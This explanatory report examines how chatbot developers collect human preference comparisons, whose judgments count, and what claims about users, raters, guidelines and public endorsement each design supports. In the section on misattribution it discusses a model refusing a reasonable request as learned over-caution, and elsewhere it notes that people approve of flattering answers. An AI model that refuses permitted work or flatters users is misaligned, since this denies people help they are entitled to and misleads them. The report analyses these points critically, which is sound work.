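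They consider it best to assign prompts and answers at random to a representative group of people. Third-party collection makes this possible because the developer decides who judges what. But random assignment measures what people in general choose when given a prompt, including people who would never send it. If future askers will resemble present ones, the average over actual askers is the better target, but it becomes a poor one when the askers change. For example, if a medical school adopts the chatbot and its students start sending 80% of the potassium questions, askers will choose the short answer only 24% of the time, but the reward model will still favor it by the old score difference of +0.66.

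### What a single verdict leaves out

An asker normally judges a pair of answers once. If the short answer wins 66% of the time, there may be two groups with opposite tastes, as in the example, or everyone may be equally undecided and would each pick it about two times in three if asked repeatedly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous, one-off choices between two answers can't distinguish these cases. The choices show the average preference, but not how much people's lasting preferences differ or how many people had no preference and picked an answer only because the form required it.

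Asking people to judge the same pair twice separates wavering from lasting differences between people. In the medical example, two askers picked at random disagree 45% of the time (2 × 0.66 × 0.34). An asker who judges the pair twice contradicts themselves 29% of the time, averaged over patients and students. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these rates, here 16 percentage points, measures the lasting differences. If all askers were equally undecided, both rates would be 45% and the gap would be zero. The developer needs repeat judgments for only a small part of the data. A "no preference" button would show how many people have no view.

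The calculation assumes that the second verdict is independent of the first. Ruth would remember her choice if asked again a minute later, and a month later the party would be over. Repeat verdicts are easier to get from paid raters, but these reveal lasting differences among the raters. If 60% of the raters always imagine a student and the rest always imagine a patient, the two groups will disagree each time, but their disagreement doesn't measure how divided the askers are.

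A single choice also doesn't show how much the answer matters to the person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. With invented numbers, suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer one point worse for 80% of customers and ten points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it makes answers 1.2 points better on average, but customers choose the answer without it in 80% of comparisons.

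In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeats would recover average benefit. They assume that someone who chooses an answer more consistently benefits more from it, as the logistic formula implies. The number of repeats needed per person and task then grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between any two models, so halving Δ adds a roughly constant number of repeats. But a site like Chatbot Arena, whose visitors vote only a few times each on average, can't easily collect repeats. The assumption that consistency reflects benefit is also doubtful, since a person can consistently choose a short answer while caring little about its length.

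### People whose choices never enter the data

First-person comparisons come only from people who use the system and agree to vote. The college chatbot has few low-income customers, and families who have never heard of it have no influence on its scores.

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to simulate what happens when one group chooses for others. They drew groups of participants, let each group pick the model with its highest average rating, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited other participants less well. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose well for the population on average, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative group chose. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's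 favorite among the few they saw, so a model with a good average rating can still be one that many people wouldn't have picked.

People can also be affected by an answer they didn't ask for. Ruth's father will hear the speech, and her brother may get an apology, but neither of them chose between the answers. The usual third-party raters don't represent them either. A developer could recruit people in their position, such as fathers who have had speeches made about them, and ask what they would have wanted.

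### Repairs and what they recover

The most direct way to fix third-party data is to tell raters who is asking. If they know that the potassium question comes from a patient, and also know what patients choose, they pick the short answer 80% of the time. But the mix of askers the developer describes has to match the real one. If half the raters read that the asker is a patient and half that the asker is a student, they choose the short answer 45% of the time, and the long one still wins. In the study by Malaviya and colleagues, the proportions were language models' guesses. The reward model also needs the same details as the raters, or it will average over the different askers again.

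Context helps most when one answer clearly meets more of the asker's needs. When Malaviya and colleagues looked only at pairs where the answers met different numbers of the stated requirements, 79% to 82% of human judges sided with the majority, compared with 71% to 75% across all pairs. Context also lets raters judge things they couldn't judge from the prompt alone. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, for example, raters compared how well each response fitted the described user's way of working.

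A developer can estimate the proportions of patients and students by asking the askers a one-line question after the answer, such as "Is this about your own test result?" With replies from 400 randomly chosen askers, the developer would estimate the share of patients at 80%, give or take about four points. Weighting the raters' verdicts by 0.8 for patients and 0.2 for students would then give 66% again, without any asker having compared two answers. The main weakness is that people who reply may differ from those who don't.

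Follow-up questions can also reveal needs that nobody thought to list. After each PRISM conversation, participants described what an ideal interaction would have looked like, in 29 words on average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend asking people to explain their choices. A follow-up can include a second verdict, but developers then have to decide what to do when it differs from the first. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on the "much better" judgments because people had so often changed the "slightly better" ones. This removes noise but also mild preferences that were real.

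Matching raters to askers addresses a different error, which is that raters may know a patient is asking and still be wrong about what patients choose. Other patients would presumably guess better. The best evidence suggests a small gain, though it comes from emotions rather than answers. Readers whom Li and colleagues matched to authors by demographics did only slightly better than the others. Matching on experience, such as having had the same blood test, might help more. The developer would also need to know something about each asker, since the mixed clusters in PRISM suggest that the developer often couldn't tell from the prompt alone which raters to match.

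None of these repairs shows whether the raters' verdicts have come closer to the askers'. To find out, a developer has to collect both on the same pairs of answers, with askers choosing while they use the chatbot and strangers judging later. A small share of the data would be enough. With 100 potassium questions, askers would pick the short answer about 66 times and strangers about 38 times, a gap roughly four times as large as chance typically produces. The developer could then add about 1.15 to the short answer's lead on similar prompts that only strangers had judged. Other kinds of prompts would need their own corrections, because raters who lean toward long answers about potassium may lean toward short birthday speeches.

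Before correcting the scores, the developer should find out why the verdicts differ, for example by telling some of the strangers that a patient is asking. Strangers who then switch to the short answer had been wrong about who was asking. Those who don't switch may be wrong about what patients want, or they may have noticed that the short answer leaves out a warning patients need. If it does leave out such a warning, moving the scores toward the askers' choices would make the model worse for patients.

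## What each design allows a developer to claim

A company that has trained a chatbot on human comparisons might claim that users prefer the new model, that trained raters judge its answers more helpful, or that it follows the company's guidelines. More ambitiously, it might claim that the model is aligned with human preferences, that it's good for its users, or that the public has endorsed its behavior. Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false. For example, raters who keep mistaking patients for students may judge the model's long answers about potassium more helpful, while most patients want the short ones.

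### Users, raters and guidelines

To show that users prefer a model, a company has to ask the people who wrote the prompts. It can show users two models' answers to something they were going to ask anyway, hide which model wrote which, and count how often they choose each one. The result holds for those users, at that time, and for those two models.

Who voted also matters. Suppose a tenth of users vote and 60% of them choose the new model. Its support among all users could be as low as 6%, if all the non-voters would have chosen the old model, or as high as 96%, if they would all have chosen the new one. Neither extreme is likely, but the votes alone don't rule them out. If the company picks users at random and gets 80% of them to vote, the same 60% result narrows the range to 48–68%.

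Third-party comparisons can't establish what users prefer, though they may predict it. Outside raters have often ranked models in roughly the same order as users did. A developer that relies on this agreement needs some users' votes to show that its own raters can predict its own users' choices between models as close in quality as the ones it is comparing.

A claim about how trained raters judged a model's answers requires third-party judgments but no users. Users' votes can't support it, because users have no training in the criteria and may never have seen them. The developer should publish the raters' instructions and qualifications, and how often they agreed before it filtered the data. "Trained raters judged the answers more helpful" is often shortened to "the model is more helpful", which readers will take to mean helpful to the person asking.

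Someone who knows the guidelines has to read a model's answers to check whether it follows them. The people asking the questions are poorly placed to do this. For example, a traveler who likes an invented flight price would vote for an answer that Anthropic told workers never to reward. Even if the company trains the model on comparisons that apply the guidelines, the model may not have learned them, so the company has to test it on new prompts.

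Those prompts can still come from users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests built from conversations that represent difficult cases in real use. The score is the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions don't break OpenAI's safety policies. These scores can show that one model breaks the policies less often than another on hard cases. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose cases that its existing models handled badly.

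### Human preferences and users' good

The claim that a model is "aligned with human preferences" doesn't specify whose preferences these are or what they are about. A first-person collection shows which answers its participants chose for their own prompts. To generalize from those choices to human preferences, a developer would need participants who resemble people in general, including people who don't use chatbots, as well as evidence that the choices are stable and an account of what the model does when people want different things. Third-party comparisons made by a criterion support the claim even less, since they are mostly judgments about which answer is better of its kind, not which one the annotator prefers. A developer can nearly always say something more exact, such as "58% of a random sample of our users in France chose the new model's answers".

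Neither design shows that a model is good for its users, since people often approve of answers that flatter them. To support that claim, a company could randomly assign users to the old or the new model and ask them a month later whether they regretted following its advice. It would have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, because those it served worst may leave first. Experts can help with part of the question. For example, a doctor can judge whether advice about a blood test was safe, but not whether the patient understood it or acted on it.

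### Three reasons to listen to a rater

A developer who claims that the public has endorsed a model's behavior is partly making a claim about who had the right to decide how the model should behave. Raters might have to decide, for example, whether a chatbot may put a joke about a father's drinking into a birthday speech. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, identifies three possible reasons why a developer should give weight to such verdicts.

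Raters can stand in for the designers, who can't read every answer themselves. The raters then try to decide as the designers would, which Coyne calls extension. The designers can overrule raters who disagree with them about the joke, since the aim was to reproduce the designers' own judgment.

Raters may instead provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether most of its members would find a joke offensive. Designers who disagree with the raters then have a reason to reconsider, because the raters may know something the designers don't.

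Finally, the raters may have authority, meaning their decision gives the developer a reason to act on it even if the developer still thinks it's mistaken. People treat the result of a fair vote this way. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater gains authority just by being hired. A group might have it, as a "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decision. That agreement is seldom explicit, but it may be implied by the role the developer gives the raters and the questions it asks them.

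These reasons call for different collections of data.

| Why the rater counts | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the verdicts | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the designers' own answers, or by how well raters agree | One verdict is usually enough, and disagreement is noise |
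| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | By how well raters agree | A majority verdict can be enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community's views well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | Keep the share of people on each side |
| Authority as representatives | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule a common starting point |

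When raters represent a divided public, a developer can check whether the raters understood the question and whether the group resembles the population. Agreement among the raters doesn't measure the quality of their feedback in this case.

Raters can't have independent authority if the developer selects them for agreeing with its staff, trains them on worked examples of the right verdict, and overrules them when they disagree. A developer also usually can't claim that raters both extend the designers' judgment and provide evidence of the truth, because the designers' opinion and the truth are separate standards. Coyne allows an exception for designers who want to follow the facts or the community's views. In that case, a company that wants correct medical answers should hire people who know medicine rather than people who think like its engineers.

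Evidence and authority fit together better. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. A jury's verdict carries weight both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the jurors were chosen at random. Combining them can still put raters in an awkward position if they believe one answer is correct but the people they represent would want another.

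Coyne finds smaller conflicts in well-known collections. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters mainly extended the researchers' judgment, but OpenAI also tested candidates' own knowledge by checking how well they recognized speech that was sensitive for different groups. Anthropic's 2022 workers mainly supplied evidence, since the researchers let them interpret "helpful" as they saw fit and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". But Anthropic also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which brought the researchers' opinions into the verdicts.

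Vague instructions cause a related problem, which Coyne calls fragmentation. A rater told to make sure answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. Raters will choose differently, and the reward model learns from the mixture. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

Coyne proposes collecting judgments about different qualities separately. Judging factual accuracy requires evidence about facts, while judging offensiveness requires evidence about a community's views. A representative group should have authority over whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. The designers may set the chatbot's style, because it is their product and affects their reputation. A developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward, and Coyne proposes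 asking whether that decision, too, belongs to the designers, to people with relevant knowledge or to the public. Separate collections take more work than a single one, though any developer that combines several qualities into one score already weighs them somehow.

### What public endorsement would take

A company that wants to say the public endorsed its model's behavior has to meet the conditions for authority by asking a representative group what the model should do for everyone and accepting the answer. Ordinary users' votes don't meet these conditions, however many there are, because a user who picks the funnier of two speeches has said which one they want, not what a chatbot should write for other people. Judgments from contractors applying the company's criteria don't meet them either.

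The nearest example is the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. Its researchers collected principles from members of the public, and a language model used those principles to judge answers. In Coyne's terms, the language model extends the judgment of the group that chose the principles. Chalkidis (2025) reports in *Decoding Alignment* that the resulting model was less socially biased in many respects than one trained on principles written by Anthropic. He also points out that the group was about 1,000 adults, all in the United States, so "the public" could at most mean the American public.

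People can approve of a model's principles without approving of its behavior. Nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be honest, but many may object to how bluntly it tells someone that their novel is dull. A company could say that a group had endorsed the model's answers only after the group had seen a good sample of them.

The table brings the six claims together.

| Claim | Design that supports it | What else it needs | What can't support it alone |
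|---|---|---|---|
| "Users prefer this model" | First-person comparisons by users, with the models' names hidden | A sample that resembles all users, a named rival model and a date | Strangers' comparisons |
| "Trained raters judge its answers more helpful" | Third-party comparisons by a written criterion | Published instructions, raters' qualifications and agreement before filtering | Users' votes |
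| "It follows our guidelines" | Judgments by people who know the guidelines, usually third-party | Tests on new prompts, including ordinary ones if the claim covers ordinary use | Users' votes, or the training data without a test |
| "It is aligned with human preferences" | First-person comparisons, but only for the people and prompts included | A sample of people in general, evidence of stability and an account of disagreements | Comparisons by a company's criterion, or votes from a few kinds of user |
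| "It is good for its users" | Neither design | Later outcomes for users of this model and of another, including people who stopped using it | Immediate approval or raters' scores |
| "The public has endorsed its behavior" | A representative group with authority, whoever writes the prompts | A question about what the model should do for everyone, a developer bound by the answer, and a check that the model complies | Users' votes, hired raters or large numbers of users |

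### What an asker has the right to decide

None of Coyne's three reasons for listening to a rater depends on who wrote the prompt. Extension, in which raters apply the company's policy, is the usual aim when contractors judge strangers' prompts, but a worker also applies that policy when marking down an invented flight price in a reply to their own question. A chemist can supply evidence about a stranger's chemistry question, and a programmer can supply evidence about her own request by testing the code. A representative group could vote on cases a company prepared, or its members could write their own prompts to see how the model behaves.

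Ruth's choice between the two drafts doesn't quite fit any of the three. She isn't extending OpenAI's or Anthropic's judgment, and she doesn't represent anyone. Her choice is excellent evidence of what she wants, but she also has a kind of authority because the speech is hers, regardless of how anyone selected her. The chatbot should therefore give her the funny draft even if a thousand randomly chosen people would have preferred the warm one.

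Ruth's authority covers only her own conversation. If a developer trains on her choice, it also affects the speeches the chatbot writes for other people whose fathers are turning seventy, and she has no right to decide what they get. For everyone else, her choice is one piece of evidence about what people who send such prompts tend to want.

A developer that wants to give askers more say over the model in general has to consider who those askers are. A few prolific workers, for example, produced most of Anthropic's early data. Researchers who treat the comparisons as evidence can give each of those workers less weight. But a developer that treats the comparisons as votes would have little basis for claiming that the group represents anyone, because a few people cast most of the votes.

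An asker can't decide everything, even in her own conversation. A patient's preference for an answer that says two medicines are safe together doesn't make them safe, and a bank robber's preference for the more useful reply gives the developer no reason to provide it. The developer also has some say over what its product will write. Coyne argues that designers may set the style because others lack standing. This is persuasive for a chatbot's default tone, but less so for a speech that Ruth will read aloud as her own. A company can reasonably refuse to write something cruel, but whether Ruth chooses to be funny hardly affects its reputation.

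### When responsibility seems to move

A developer that misdescribes why its raters' judgments count can also mislead people about who is responsible for the model. Coyne calls this misattribution. It happens when a developer's public account of its process contradicts itself or doesn't match how the process works.

Suppose a company hires raters, keeps those who agree with its staff, gives them detailed rules and discards verdicts it considers wrong. When the model then refuses a reasonable request, the company says that people preferred cautious answers. This makes the refusal sound like the raters' decision, or even the public's, when the company had fixed most of it in advance. Coyne compares this to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering", in which someone uses a technology to distance themselves from their own decision.

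A charge of misattribution depends on what the developer says as well as on what it does. Meta discarded comparisons in which Llama 2 workers chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, which is a defensible way to apply a safety policy. It would be misattribution only if Meta credited the model's caution to the workers' preferences. OpenAI largely avoided the problem with InstructGPT by stating that the model reflected its researchers' preferences as well as the raters'.

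Developers give up some responsibility when they have good reason not to interfere. If a company defers to toxicologists about a dose and their advice is wrong, the toxicologists are partly at fault. Coyne notes that extension has the advantage of leaving responsibility with the developer, and it may be better to have one party clearly answerable than several who can blame each other.

### What developers disclose

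To tell which of these claims a company can make, an outsider needs to know who wrote the prompts, who compared the responses, what question they had to answer and which judgments the company discarded. Chalkidis looked for this information in the public documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents covered models up to GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. He scored each model family's documents on ten questions, including how the developer chose its prompts and how it hired and prepared its raters, from 0 (no information available) to 4 (complete information).

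Chalkidis found that only the GPT, Claude and Llama projects had published detailed information about their prompts and raters, nearly all of it in their first papers, in 2022 and 2023. For later models, Chalkidis found little or nothing about either. The Gemini 1.5 report mentions only prompts chosen to cover safety policies and use cases. Alibaba describes in some detail how it selected prompts for Qwen 2, but doesn't say whether it used them for comparisons.

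Even the better documents are easy to misread. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers wrote prompts and contractors compared the answers. Yet Chalkidis counts about 41,000 customer prompts in the data and wonders how OpenAI collected comparisons from customers who had received no guidelines. If a researcher studying this question can confuse the two groups, a casual reader who sees "data from our customers" will probably confuse them too.

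Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline besides commercial secrecy. Companies now write mostly about reasoning and agents, they may have changed little in how they collect human feedback, and they rely more on judgments by AI models. He also argues that when companies say nothing about their raters, they hide the work of people the models depend on, many of them in poorer countries.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This is partly to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The European Commission provides the form in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The forms companies have completed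 cover public datasets, licensed and crawled material, user data and synthetic data, but have no question about who compared answers. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists models whose summaries researchers couldn't find, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

Anthropic discloses the most about human judgments. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and says that Anthropic may train on a user's chats if the user sends feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agrees. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 adds that Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's section on these workers doesn't say whether they choose between answers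 to their own prompts or to someone else's.

OpenAI's documents contain less about comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, if their settings allow it. OpenAI and its vendors also create data, sometimes with experienced professionals who reproduce real office work. The summary doesn't mention comparisons between answers. The training section of the GPT-6 Astra system card describes the data only as diverse and filtered, while the card for the earlier GPT-5.6 named publicly available information from the internet as one source.

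For the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists "human-preference data" and, separately, users' chats with the Gemini apps. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the same two items. Neither document identifies the people who gave the preferences. The *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Google zero points on disclosure of how it acquires data, even though Google had mentioned human preference data in its answer.

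"User data" in these documents may mean only prompts that contractors later judged, as with InstructGPT, though readers could easily take it to mean users' own judgments. A thumbs-up is a first-person judgment, but Anthropic's summary doesn't specify whether the company trains on the rating itself or only on the conversation being rated.

These gaps matter only for some claims. In the September card, Anthropic describes its aim as an assistant whose behavior "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution", the document in which the company sets out how Claude should behave. This specifies the standard and its source, so the claim doesn't depend on who wrote the workers' prompts. In its earlier documents for Claude 3 and Claude 3.7, as Chalkidis reports, Anthropic wrote more broadly of aligning Claude "with human values", partly on the ground that the constitution drew on the Universal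 Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration's wide support among governments isn't evidence that people in general approve of how a chatbot applies it.

OpenAI's wording in the GPT-6 Astra card is also mostly modest. OpenAI writes that its reasoning models follow "specific guidelines and model policies we've set", which is a claim about its own standard. It then adds that the models therefore "provide more helpful answers". Following a company's policies doesn't make answers more helpful, and OpenAI doesn't identify in that section who judged that they were.

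Google and Alibaba made claims that went further beyond what they disclosed about their raters. Google wrote in its first Gemini report that it trained reward models to "align with human preferences as closely as possible", and Alibaba wrote that training had aligned Qwen 2 with human values. Chalkidis found no account from either company of how it hired or trained the raters who made these comparisons, or of how representative they were of people in general. Most developers he surveyed made no claim about human values.

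### Testing the finished model

A developer might reply that the source of the training data doesn't matter if the finished model is good. This is largely right for claims about performance. If users choose a model's answers in a fair blind test, they prefer that model, even if the company trained it entirely on judgments from strangers or another AI model. Training on users' own choices also doesn't show that users will like the result, since the training may have gone wrong.

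Either the person who asked the question or someone else can judge a model's responses in a test. A company that trains on users' votes and tests with contractors can report what the contractors thought. To claim that users prefer the model, it has to test with users, and it has to choose the sample and word the questions as carefully as it would for training data.

Repeated testing also makes the results less reliable. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, all exactly as good as the old one, and collects 400 votes on each against the old model. Chance typically moves each result by about 2.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will on average win about 55% of its votes. If the company publishes that score, it will be reporting mostly luck. It can avoid this by testing the chosen version again with new users.

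Test results also may not hold for prompts and people unlike those in the test. If users in a test asked mainly for recipes and emails, the result is little evidence of how well the model answers medical questions. An outsider who knew whether patients or doctors had judged the medical answers in training would have some idea of what to expect, but a test on medical questions would be better evidence.

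No test of a model's answers can show who decided how it should behave. Two companies could release identical models even if one let a representative group set binding rules and the other's engineers happened to write the same rules. Users would rate the two models equally, and so would trained raters, but only the first company could claim that the public had a say in the rules.
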